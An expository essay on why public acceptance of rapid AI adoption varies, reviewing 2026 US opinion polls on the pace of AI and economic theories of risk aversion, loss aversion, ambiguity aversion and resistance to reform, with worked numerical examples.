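# Public willingness to accept rapid technological change: how attitudes to risk and uncertainty shape support for AI

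## The question, the basic ideas and where opinion stands

Acceptance of a technology is the willingness to see it adopted at a given speed. People state it in surveys and show it in what they buy, use and vote for. Some people welcome rapid technological change, while others in the same country who read the same news want it slowed. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have offered several explanations for the difference.

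Artificial intelligence (AI) is the current test of those explanations. The term covers computer systems that do work that used to need a human mind, such as writing, programming and diagnosis. Use of AI is spreading quickly, and many users are uneasy about it. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of US adults used chatbots such as ChatGPT in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. In the same survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

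The reasons behind that second figure matter for policy. Better information may reassure voters who dislike not knowing the odds. Voters who expect to lose their income, and have no insurance against it, will want money or training, and learning more about how fast AI is improving could well make them more worried.

### Risk, loss and the status quo

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economics of choice. A person faces risk when they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as with a bet on a fair coin. They face uncertainty, which economists also call ambiguity, when they do not know the probabilities. Uncertainty aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds. Most of people's questions about AI involve uncertainty in this sense, but the simpler case of known odds shows most clearly how a sensible person can turn down a gamble that pays as well, on average,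 as the alternative.

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. For example, a person with $10,000 might be offered either $1,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $2,000, both of which pay $1,000 on average. To predict the choice, economists give each level of wealth a utility, a number for how good it is to the person, and assume that the person picks the option with the higher average utility. With logarithmic utility, equal percentage rises in wealth are equally good, so going from $10,000 to $11,000 adds as much utility as going from $20,000 to $22,000. An extra dollar therefore matters less the more the person already has.

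The sure $1,000 leaves this person with $11,000, which has a natural logarithm of 9.3057. The gamble leaves them with either $12,000 or $10,000, and the logarithms of those amounts, 9.3927 and 9.2103, average 9.3015. A guaranteed wealth of about $10,954 would give the same figure, so the gamble is worth about $954 to them and they take the $1,000.

The risk lowers the gamble's value to them by $46, and the size of that reduction depends on how much money they already have. The gamble is worth about $995 to a person with $100,000 and the same logarithmic utility, but only about $732 to a person with $1,000. So two people with the same attitude to risk, in the sense of the same utility function, can behave differently because one has less wealth.

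Loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, is a separate reason to refuse a gamble. Losses are measured from a starting point, usually what the person has now, and the first gamble could not take anyone below it. A change at work that brings an even chance of gaining $1,500 or losing $1,000 could, although it yields an average gain of $250. The person with $10,000 and logarithmic utility accepts the change, which is worth about $173 to them. Someone who considers only gains and losses, and counts every dollar lost as two, refuses because the possible loss weighs as much as a $2,000 gain and the possible gain is only $1,500. That person would also refuse an even chance of gaining $15 or losing $10, even though the risk lowers the bet's value to the first person by less than a cent.

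Status quo bias means favouring the present state because it is the present state. It can come from loss aversion, since almost any change involves some loss, from habit, or from fear of choosing a change that goes wrong. Reluctance to change is not always a bias, because learning a new system takes time and a person who has built a life around one occupation has reasons to want to keep it. Researchers can test for the bias by varying which option they describe as the current one. If people prefer whichever option is described that way, even though switching would take no money, time or effort, the label explains their preference.

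A person with no aversion to risk or loss can still want AI slowed if they expect its harms to outweigh its benefits on average. A survey respondent who says AI is moving too fast may dislike risk in general or may expect AI in particular to turn out badly, and their answer alone doesn't show which.

### How researchers measure attitudes to risk

To separate them, researchers have to measure attitudes to risk on their own, which they do mainly in two ways. One is to offer lotteries. People get a list of choices between a fixed gamble, say a 50% chance of $2,000, and a sure sum that rises by $50 with each row. Most people take the gamble in the early rows and later switch to the sure sum, and researchers use the switching point to measure their attitude to risk. The person with $10,000 and logarithmic utility would still gamble against $950 and would switch at $1,000. A person indifferent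 to risk would switch only when the sure sum passed $1,000. In practice the sums are usually much smaller, and researchers often pay out one of the choices for real to encourage careful answers.

The other way to measure attitudes to risk is to ask people about them. People typically rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, either in general or in one area such as money, health or work.

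Lotteries and self-ratings can rank the same people differently. A lottery fixes the odds and the stakes, but the stakes are small, the task needs some arithmetic, and a confused respondent can look cautious or reckless by accident. A self-rating draws on how people have actually lived, but people judge themselves by different standards, and a firefighter who compares herself with her colleagues may choose only a 5. The two methods also measure different things. A lottery in which nobody can lose money is a poor measure of loss aversion, while people rating their own willingness to take risks probably consider losses and unknown odds, among other things. The finding that "risk-averse" people oppose a technology can therefore mean different things, depending on how risk aversion was measured.

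### What Americans say about the pace of AI

The most direct way to measure acceptance is to ask people about speed. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 US adults about the pace of AI development between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026), the Associated Press story on the poll, adds that 27% thought the pace was about right. NORC drew the respondents from a panel that it recruits by random sampling. The margin of error for the whole sample is plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, so the 64% is well above half even after allowing for sampling error.

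Majorities in both parties also answered "too fast", though the share was larger among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting US workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The parties are closer on what the government should do. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans supported human control, worker protection and innovation, but that the parties split over competition with other countries and harm to the environment. Asked about the parties themselves, 39% of adults trusted neither to do a good job of handling AI.

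Other pollsters got similar figures in 2026. In January, six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI in the United States was moving too quickly, three in ten thought the pace was right and 6% thought it was too slow (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). On 9–11 May, the online polling firm YouGov found that 71% of a sample of 1,549 adult citizens thought the pace was too fast (YouGov, 2026; The Economist/YouGov, 2026). When YouGov asked a similar question three weeks later, the figure was 65% in a sample of 1,604 (YouGov, 2026; The Economist/YouGov, 2026). In July it was 63%.

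| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No view given | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| YouGov, July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| Labow, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

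The polls agree on a figure of around 64% partly because they offered different answer options. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. The answers in YouGov's early May poll add up to 100%, and those in its next poll to 88%, which suggests that only the later respondents could decline to give a view. That alone could account for most of the apparent fall from 71% to 65%. Among people who gave a view, three in four in Pew's survey thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about two in three in AP-NORC's. More people in the AP-NORC and Fox News polls also wanted AI to go faster. The questions in both polls were specifically about AI in the United States, and some respondents may have had rival countries in mind, though nothing in the results confirms this.

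Results for smaller groups are harder to interpret. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 22 points in the AP-NORC poll but 9, 5 and 12 points in the three YouGov polls, so the size of the partisan divide is much less certain than its direction. Even the direction of the age difference is in doubt. YouGov found that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30, and Fox News also found older voters more worried about speed. But in the AP-NORC poll, according to Fortune, people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or older.

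Pew's *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), published on 9 December, is the most recent measure of opinion. It reports that Americans have become more worried that AI is moving too fast, and that young adults are driving a rise in concern about its effects on education and the environment.

### Why other questions give other answers

Besides asking about the speed of change, pollsters ask whether people feel excited or nervous, whether benefits exceed risks, and which policy they would choose. A group can be positive on one of these measures and wary on another, as adults under 30 were in YouGov's early May poll. They were the age group most likely to call the pace about right, and 45% of them thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would bring economic gains for everyone, compared with fewer than a third of people aged 45 and over. Yet 60% of them were somewhat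 or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, a higher share than among older people. These views are compatible, because a person can believe that AI will benefit the economy and also eliminate their own first job.

Poll results on AI depend a good deal on how the middle answer is worded and whether people can also say "don't know". McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report on a June Pew survey of 3,488 adults in which 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. When Gallup (2026) asked about harm and good, 52% saw equal amounts of each and 39% saw more harm. YouGov (2025) asked Americans to weigh AI's benefits for society against its drawbacks and allowed "don't know" as an answer. Only 20% called them equal, while 36% thought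 the drawbacks were greater, 25% thought the benefits were, and 19% did not know. A newspaper could truthfully report from these three polls that most Americans are worried about AI, that most see equal harm and good in it, or that no view has a majority.

Even the trends differ between Pew and Gallup. Pew's share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Gallup's share who see more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. Gallup's figures suggest that the public warmed to AI between 2023 and 2025, while Pew's show hardly any warming. Pew's figures do show a steep rise in concern among adults under 30, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

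Questions that let people pick several feelings show mixed feelings better. In a poll of 1,099 adult citizens in the spring, YouGov (2026) found that 54% felt cautious about advances in AI, 47% concerned and 38% skeptical. The shares add up to well over 100% because many people chose more than one, and caution need not mean opposition. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people can be surprised by the pace and still be pleased with it.

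Answers also depend on whose life the question is about, and people are usually more pessimistic about AI when asked about society than when asked about themselves. In Pew's February survey, 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to be good. For themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%. YouGov found a wider gap, with 41% expecting AI to affect the economy negatively and 17% positively, while 37% thought it would be good for them personally and 35% bad. YouGov notes that, on many subjects, Americans tend to be more hopeful about their own lives than about other people's.

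Policy questions require a choice, and the result depends on how the pollster describes the options. In a December 2025 poll described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Each option paired a speed with a reason, so neither clearly suited a voter who wanted fast development for the sake of medicine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a September 2026 poll, reports that Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about what AI will do for science. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports both hope and worry in polling from the same month.

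People's use of AI suggests more acceptance than their answers about the speed of change. About a quarter of adults in Pew's February survey used chatbots every day. But people may use a tool because an employer expects it, and they may be happy with it in one role and refuse it in another. In the survey behind Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 27% used AI daily, but fewer than one in ten would let it decide without supervision who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who gets medical treatment first. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted AI kept out of it altogether.

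Nearly all the national polls ask about "AI" and leave respondents to decide what the word covers, which is a weakness because support varies with how AI is used. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that people tend to support AI where it seems to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties. Yet 99 of the studies dealt with AI in general. They also separate attitudes, trust and acceptance, which researchers often use interchangeably, and define "acceptance" as willingness to use AI. A nurse who uses a chatbot every day and votes for a candidate who promises to slow AI down has accepted AI by that definition, but not by one that includes accepting the speed of adoption.

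Nearly 60% of the reviewed studies were surveys, and about 12% were survey experiments, in which researchers vary something at random and observe how the answers change. Ordinary surveys are good at showing which views go together. In YouGov's early May poll, 74% of those very worried about losing jobs they rely on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, compared with 35% of those not worried at all. Worrying about their jobs could make people more pessimistic about AI. It could equally be that people who already dislike AI expect the worst from it at work, or that something else, such as distrust of the companies involved, causes both.

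### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why some people accept rapid technological change more readily than others, and more than one can be true of the same person. The simplest is that some people tolerate risk better. Another is that people object less to the risks of AI than to not knowing the odds. Some economists and political scientists argue that people resist change when they would lose from it and receive no compensation in the form of income, insurance, training or services. A fourth explanation is that people fear losing their standing in society and the meaning they find in work, which money may not replace. The last is that people judge those in charge of a technology more than the technology itself, and want it slowed when they do not trust the companies that build it or the governments that oversee it.

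## The case that people differ in their tolerance for risk

Some people avoid risk in all areas of life. They fix their mortgage rate, stay in a steady job and prefer a sure $1,000 to an even chance of $2,000. Rapid adoption of AI could bring large gains or large losses, so these people should want it to go more slowly, regardless of their politics or how much they know about computers. On this account, people's attitudes to AI follow from a tolerance for risk that they had long before they heard of it.

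Most of the research that tests this idea compares women with men. Women tend to choose the safer option in lotteries, and they tend to be warier of AI. In the January 2026 Fox News poll, they were more likely than men to say that the use of AI was moving too quickly. If women's caution in lotteries explains their wariness of AI, that is good evidence for a general disposition towards risk.

### The gender gap

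The fullest study of the question is by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026, *PNAS Nexus*). In November 2023 they surveyed 3,049 people in Canada and the United States from a YouGov volunteer panel. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI, which produces text and images, outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38.

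Both figures are just below the midpoint, so women on average leaned slightly towards disagreeing. Their average rating was 11% higher than men's. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), from the university where Magistro works, describes women as about 11% more likely than men to think the risks outweigh the benefits, but averages do not show how many people fall on each side of the midpoint. The gap is about as large as the one in views on trade, where women favour protection from imports more than men do. Magistro notes that earlier research traced part of that difference to risk.

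The researchers proposed two causes for the gap between women's and men's views of AI. One was risk aversion, which they measured with a single choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000. More women than men took the certain money, whatever their level of education. The other was exposure to AI, which they measured mainly by education because they reasoned that graduates can adapt more easily when AI changes their work. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, they also checked their results with ratings of individual jobs. Among people without a degree, women held more exposed jobs than men did, largely because of the occupations that women have traditionally entered.

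Education and people's choice in the lottery both predicted their attitudes to AI. People without a degree saw more risk in AI than graduates did, and women saw more than men within each education group. Among people who chose the gamble over a sure $1,000, men and women rated AI about equally risky. A clear gender gap appeared only among those who chose the sure $1,000.

To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers ran a preregistered experiment. Participants read about an employer considering generative AI, with a chance of between 30% and 100% that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed. When a net gain in jobs was certain, women supported adoption about as much as men. As the chance fell, women's support dropped faster, and at 30% they averaged 2.63 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.98 for men. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* adds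 that women's support for government regulation rose as the outlook for jobs worsened, while men's barely changed.

Women were no less favourable than men towards a company that was certain to create jobs, which seems to count against the explanation that they simply dislike AI or feel less comfortable with it. People's written answers also fit an explanation based on attitudes to risk. Women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they did not know what the benefits of AI were, and men more often mentioned efficiency or advances in medicine and science. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty", though economists would say the experiment tested attitudes to risk rather than uncertainty, because participants knew the odds.

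### What the study leaves open

People's choices in the lottery do not fully explain why women were warier of AI than men. Among those who took the sure $1,000, women were still warier. Either the lottery missed differences in risk aversion between these women and men, or something else made the women warier.

The choice between a sure sum and a gamble could easily have missed differences in people's tolerance for risk. The sure sum equals the gamble's average payoff, so anyone with even a slight dislike of risk will take the sure sum. This puts slightly and strongly risk-averse people in the same group. A list of choices with a rising sure sum would have separated them. The choice also does not measure loss aversion, although much of people's worry about AI is about losing what they have.

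The experiment has a different problem. Lowering the chance of a job gain changes both the average outcome and how much the outcomes vary. Suppose a company's use of AI will either add 100 jobs, with probability p, or cut 100, with probability 1 − p. The average change is 200p − 100 jobs, which falls steadily as p falls. The variance, which measures how widely the outcomes spread around their average, is 40,000 × p(1 − p). It is zero when p is 100%, peaks at 50% and is lower again at 30%. The table shows the square root of the variance, the standard deviation, which is measured in jobs.

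| Chance of adding jobs | Average change in jobs | Standard deviation | Average if each lost job counts double | Gap between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| 70% | +40 | 92 | +10 | 30 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 | −50 | 50 |
| 30% | −40 | 92 | −110 | 70 |

Lowering the chance of a net gain from 50% to 30% makes the company's plan worse on average but slightly less variable. If women differed from men only in disliking variability more, the gender gap would be widest at 50% and equal at 30% and 70%. But Borwein and colleagues describe women's support as falling more sharply than men's as the chance declines. That seems closer to the last column, in which one person counts every lost job as two.

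People who count losses double are loss-averse, but people with other attitudes would show the same pattern of support. In the standard theory, the plan is worth p times the utility of the gain plus (1 − p) times the utility of the loss. If two people value the gain equally, the values they place on the plan differ by (1 − p) times the difference in how they value the loss, whatever the reason for that difference. A risk-averse person minds the loss more because each further step down matters more than the one before. Someone who isn't risk-averse will also mind it more if she expects the cuts to be deep, or to fall on clerical workers like her. And a person who distrusts forecasts may treat any odds below 100% as worse than the stated figure. All of them would support the plan fully at 100%, but their support would fall faster than other people's as the odds fell.

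A better test would hold the average outcome fixed. Researchers could ask people to choose between a certain gain of 40 jobs and a gamble with a 70% chance of gaining 100 jobs and a 30% chance of losing 100. Both options add 40 jobs on average, so participants who believed the numbers and still preferred the certain gain would be doing so because they dislike risk or losses, not because they expect little from AI.

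The men's answers need explaining as much as the women's. The men's average of 2.98 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, even though a plan with a 30% chance of a net gain in jobs has a 70% chance of no net gain. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt*, object to treating men's lower concern as the benchmark. They analysed a UK government survey of 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024, in which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes. The gap was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health and the environment. It exceeded 45 percentage points in some groups of young, digitally skilled people with strong worries about society, though figures for such narrow groups are likely to be imprecise.

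Stephany and Duszynski see women's lower use as a reasonable response to unresolved harms. They matched similar people across the two years and found that greater optimism about AI's effect on society went with a larger increase in use among women than among men. That matters for the dispositional account because optimism is a belief about AI, and people can revise beliefs much faster than temperament. Dolan (2025) describes related research in which perceived usefulness shaped people's views of AI more strongly than fears about safety or harm. If that holds for attitudes to AI at work, people in the job experiment may have been responding mainly to the shrinking benefit.

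Job exposure alone does not explain why women see AI as riskier than men do. According to Fortune (2026), women saw more risk whether AI was likely to complement their work or to automate it. The result also depends on which fear researchers ask about. In a survey of about 1,150 people, *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* found that men were slightly more anxious than women about AI replacing jobs (average scores of 2.95 and 2.83), while women were more afraid of machines rebelling against people (3.10 to 2.95). If women's caution came mainly from their jobs, they should have been more anxious than men about job replacement.

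If women do tolerate risk less, they may have learned this caution. Magistro attributes part of the pattern to boys getting more encouragement in mathematics and science as they grow up, and to women's long exclusion from technical fields. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, which found that women reported more anxiety about AI and less knowledge of it, gives similar reasons, including a lack of role models. If these explanations are right, women's caution about AI could shrink as more of them enter these fields, even if their attitudes to lotteries stayed the same.

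### Evidence outside gender

A general disposition toward risk should also predict differences among women and among men, but few studies have tested this with a separate measure of risk preference. *Exploring household adoption and usage of generative AI* (Gambacorta, Jappelli and Oliviero, 2025) comes close. It uses an Italian survey from April 2024, many of whose respondents had earlier answered questions about their openness to risk or innovation. Among people who had heard of generative AI, those who scored one standard deviation higher on openness were about 1 percentage point more likely to have used it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point less likely to 3 points more likely, so there may be no effect.

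The same survey allows a rough test of whether differences in risk tolerance explain the gender gap. Men were 7.7 points more likely than women to have used generative AI before the researchers controlled for openness to risk, trust and social activity, and 7.8 points more likely afterwards. If women used it less because they tolerate risk less, the gap should have narrowed. Men's lead in having heard of generative AI did shrink, from 7.3 points to 5.5, but openness to risk hardly predicted who had heard of it, so the other measures or the smaller sample probably explain the change. This evidence is indirect because using a chatbot is not the same as supporting rapid adoption, and the measure of openness to risk also captures a taste for novelty.

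A person's caution may also vary from one technology to another. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Risk Preference and Risk Perception When Adopting High-Risk and Low-Risk AI*, surveyed 406 people about self-driving cars and algorithms that recommend films or products. Socioeconomic groups showed different levels of risk aversion and risk seeking for the two technologies. If people carried a single attitude to risk from one decision to the next, their answers would have been more consistent.

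Differences in disposition explain the overall level of concern even less well. Verasight's *Americans take an average amount of risk* (2024) reports a January 2024 survey in which 1,000 people placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very risk-averse to very willing to take risks. 43% chose the risk-taking side, 31% the cautious side and 26% the middle. If everyone in the cautious and middle groups thought AI was moving too fast and nobody else did, the total would be 57%, below the 64% in the AP-NORC poll. So some self-described risk-takers probably want AI to slow down too.

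A stable trait also cannot explain sudden changes, such as the 16-point rise in concern among adults under 30 that Pew recorded between 2024 and 2026. It could make some people react more strongly than others to the same news, but the news, or how people interpret it, would have to change before their concern did.

### Risk and political sides

If caution about AI were a matter of temperament, it might also vary with people's politics. Psychologists have linked conservatism to greater sensitivity to threat and uncertainty, and *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) applied this idea to AI in five studies. In the first, 400 users of MTurk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, rated their social conservatism and how comfortable they would be relying on AI. After controlling for age, gender, income and education, a person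 one standard deviation more conservative than another was 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI diagnosing disease and 0.19 less comfortable with it driving cars.

These effects are small. On its own, conservatism accounted for about 1% of the variation in comfort with medical AI and 4% for driverless cars. The gender gap also appears in these data, with women about 10 points less comfortable than men on a 100-point scale.

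In the second study, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks. Conservatives trusted it slightly less than other people did with consequential tasks such as flying a plane (by 0.04 standard deviations), and about as much with minor ones such as recommending music. The third study found that conservatives saw driverless cars as riskier and that this could explain their lower trust. But Castelo and Ward measured how risky people thought AI was, not how much risk they were willing to take. A person who loves gambling can still think that a particular car is likely to crash. In the last two studies, arguments for medical AI based on purity, tradition and patriotism did not raise conservatives' support for it.

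By 2026 the political divide looked different. In the December 2025 poll that Balara describes, liberals were more likely than conservatives to want slower development. Democrats have also been more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast, by 77% to 68% in YouGov's early May poll and 71% to 66% in its poll of 29 May–1 June. Pew had recorded part of this shift earlier. Progressive Review's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reprints a Pew analysis, says Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but the parties were nearly level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%.

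Conservatives' and liberals' temperaments are unlikely to have reversed in five years, so part of the difference in results may come from the questions. Castelo and Ward asked about relying on AI for particular tasks, while the pollsters asked about the pace of development. A conservative could refuse to ride in a driverless car and still want American companies to move quickly, particularly when the question mentions China, as Balara's did. The party gaps are also modest in several of these surveys, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from its own national survey that AI is not a polarised issue.

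Risk aversion can lead people to either political side on other subjects too. *Risk Aversion and the Gender Gap in the Vote* (Oshri, Harsgor and colleagues, 2022) argues that women are less likely than men to vote for populist radical right parties because they are more averse to the social and electoral risks of doing so. Someone who dislikes risk may therefore reject both a radical right party and a new technology that the left distrusts, so predicting their politics requires knowing which option looks dangerous at the time.

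### The same loss from AI or from a person

An experiment could test the dispositional account more directly by keeping the risk the same and changing only whether AI is the cause. Jung Sook You registered such a trial, *AI versus Human Sources of Earnings Risk and Perceived Economic Well-Being*, in August 2026, but it has no results yet. Under the plan, 645 working adults in the United States will imagine a 50% chance of losing some of their tasks within a year. In one version the tasks go to an AI system, and in the other they go to another person. Either way, losing the tasks cuts earnings by 40% with no set end date, so the average loss is 20% of earnings. Participants will rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they would be with their finances while they wait to find out whether this happens.

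If only the odds and the stakes matter, both groups should give similar ratings. Lower ratings in the AI group would mean that people care about where a risk comes from as well as how large it is. They might think losing work to a machine is less fair or harder to recover from, and You plans to ask about both possibilities.

Similar ratings would be weaker evidence, because the trial mainly measures satisfaction with money, not support for AI. The trial could also miss a small effect, since a sample of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Participants in both groups also know they have exactly a 50% chance of losing their tasks, whereas workers who worry about AI today have no such figure.

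## The case that people object to not knowing the odds

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of earlier fires, but there are no records of earlier economies with AI like today's from which to estimate a worker's chance of losing her job. On this account, people object to not knowing how large the dangers of AI are, and might accept the same dangers if they knew. Someone who happily takes gambles with known odds could still want AI slowed, and a reliable forecast could change her mind even if it was no more optimistic than her own best guess.

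### Ellsberg's urns

The classic evidence that people dislike unknown odds is a thought experiment in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, while the mix in the other is not disclosed. A player bets on a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colour matches.

Many people would rather bet on the known urn than the mystery urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No estimate of the odds can justify both choices, because red and black would each need to have less than a 50% chance in the mystery urn, and their chances must add up to 100%. Risk aversion doesn't explain the choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Suspicion doesn't fully explain them either, since an urn filled in advance can't be stacked against both colours.

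The statistician Leonard Savage had argued that a rational person acts as if they had a probability in mind for every event, even without any statistics. Ellsberg replied that many reasonable people don't choose this way and don't want to, but that their choices are still deliberate and orderly. He collected the answers informally, from colleagues among others, but the pattern led to a large field of research. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, consider that both unknown odds and people's dislike of them are found everywhere outside the laboratory.

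One rule that produces these choices is to judge each option by the worst probability that seems plausible. Gilboa and Schmeidler formalized it in 1989 as maxmin expected utility. A player who thinks the mystery urn could hold anything from 30 to 70 red balls treats a bet on either red or black as having a 30% chance of winning, so she prefers the known urn both times.

A worker who follows the same rule may refuse a change that looks good on her own best guess. Suppose a new system will either raise her income by $5,000 or cut it by $5,000, and she knows only that the chance of a gain is between 40% and 80%. At the midpoint of 60%, the change is worth $1,000 on average (60% of $5,000 minus 40% of $5,000), and she would accept it if she went by that figure. At 40% it is worth −$1,000, so under the worst-case rule she refuses.

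Now suppose that better research narrows the range to between 52% and 68%. The midpoint is still 60%, so the likely outcome has not improved, but the worst case is now a gain of $200, and she accepts. Research that narrowed the range to between 40% and 50% would leave her as opposed as before.

Few people can be this strict, since the rule ignores everything except the bottom of the range. Ellsberg's own version takes a weighted average of the best guess and the worst case, giving the best guess more weight the more confident a person is in it. If that weight is c, between 0 and 1, the change is worth $2,000 × c − $1,000 to the worker, and she accepts when c is above one half. Two colleagues with the same best guess and the same range can therefore disagree because one trusts the forecast more. A third colleague, who looks mainly at the top of the range, sees a change worth $3,000 and may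 welcome it because the odds are unknown.

Someone can turn the change down without being averse to uncertainty. The person with $10,000 and logarithmic utility would refuse even if she knew the chance of a gain was exactly 60%, because she is risk-averse enough to require a chance of about 63%.

### When nobody knows who will win

People who mind neither risk nor unknown odds can still reject a change because they don't know whether they will gain or lose from it. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) worked out how this happens. They wanted to explain why businesses in countries such as South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed opening the economy to trade and later became the policy's firmest defenders.

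Their argument also applies to 100 workers voting on whether to bring a new technology into their industry. Forty know that they will gain $5,000. Of the other 60, 20 will gain $5,000 and 40 will lose $5,000, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining and a two-in-three chance of losing, which averages out at a loss of about $1,667. The workers who are unsure all vote no and defeat the technology, although 60 of the 100 workers would have gained from it and the group would have been $100,000 better off overall.

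Fernandez and Rodrik call this uncertainty, but the 60 workers know the odds exactly, so strictly speaking they face a risk. Unknown odds can add to the resistance. Suppose the 60 believe that between 20 and 44 of them will gain. If they judge the technology by the midpoint of 32 winners, each expects to gain about $333, and everyone votes for it. If they judge it by the worst case of 20 winners, each again expects to lose $1,667, and they block it.

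Ignorance can also help a change pass. In Fernandez and Rodrik's reverse example, converted to the same units, 10 workers know they will gain $7,500. The other 90 know only that 20 of them will gain that amount and 70 will lose about $1,667, so each expects to gain about $370. Everyone therefore votes for the change, which will leave 70 of them worse off.

The present state has an advantage because voters can discover their mistake only when they adopt a harmful change. The 70 losers then know who they are and can vote to reverse it. When voters reject a beneficial change, they learn nothing about who would have gained, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. The outcome looks like status quo bias, although no voter favours the present state for its own sake. Voters may even reject a change they expect to benefit from if they think a later vote will undo it. In the model, workers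 have to pay for retraining before they find out how well they suit the new industry, and a reform may not last long enough for them to recover that cost.

In a comment on the paper, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), Ciccone uses the same model to argue that reforms may last longer than this suggests. A reform encourages people to move into the activities that gain from it. Once they have moved, they have a reason to keep the reform, even if they would have voted against it had they known from the start how they would fare. Voters may then fail to reverse a harmful change as well, so the bias towards the status quo is weaker.

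The public seldom votes on whether to adopt AI, because companies make that decision. This makes AI more like the trade reforms, which authoritarian governments imposed before most of the winners knew they would gain. If the model applies, opposition to AI should fall as people find out how it affects them if most of them gain, and harden if most of them lose. Opposition to the trade reforms did fall after most people gained, but these reforms are the best-known successes, so they can't show how often opponents of a change come to support it.

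The winners could also promise to pay the losers. In the example of 100 workers, the 60 winners gain $300,000, more than enough to cover the $200,000 the 40 losers lose. But the winners are a majority once the change has happened, and Fernandez and Rodrik point out that they would then have an incentive to break the agreement. Workers who don't yet know which group they will be in therefore have good reason to doubt the promise when they vote.

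### Dread, novelty and choice

Economists describe hazards by how likely they are and how much harm they would do. Psychologists have found that people also judge a hazard by whether they chose it, whether they can control it, and how much they dread it.

The engineer Chauncey Starr helped start this research in 1969 by studying what people did instead of what they said. He assumed that society found the risks it had tolerated in the past acceptable, and compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits. He concluded that the public accepts roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. He also found that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people will tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

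Starr's figures do not hold up when his data are reanalysed. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted new curves to the same points and found that voluntary risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary group had only four points, and one of them, natural disasters, had no measured benefit. For the other three (driving, commercial flights and electric power), risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit. The two curves also cross, so any fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk is speculative. Starr's inputs were doubtful too. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but a different, reasonable method gives about $100.

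Otway and Cohen accepted that people care about control and the chance to avoid a hazard. They objected more broadly that behaviour does not reliably show what people consent to. For example, Americans drove more as driving became safer, but they were also getting richer and could afford more cars.

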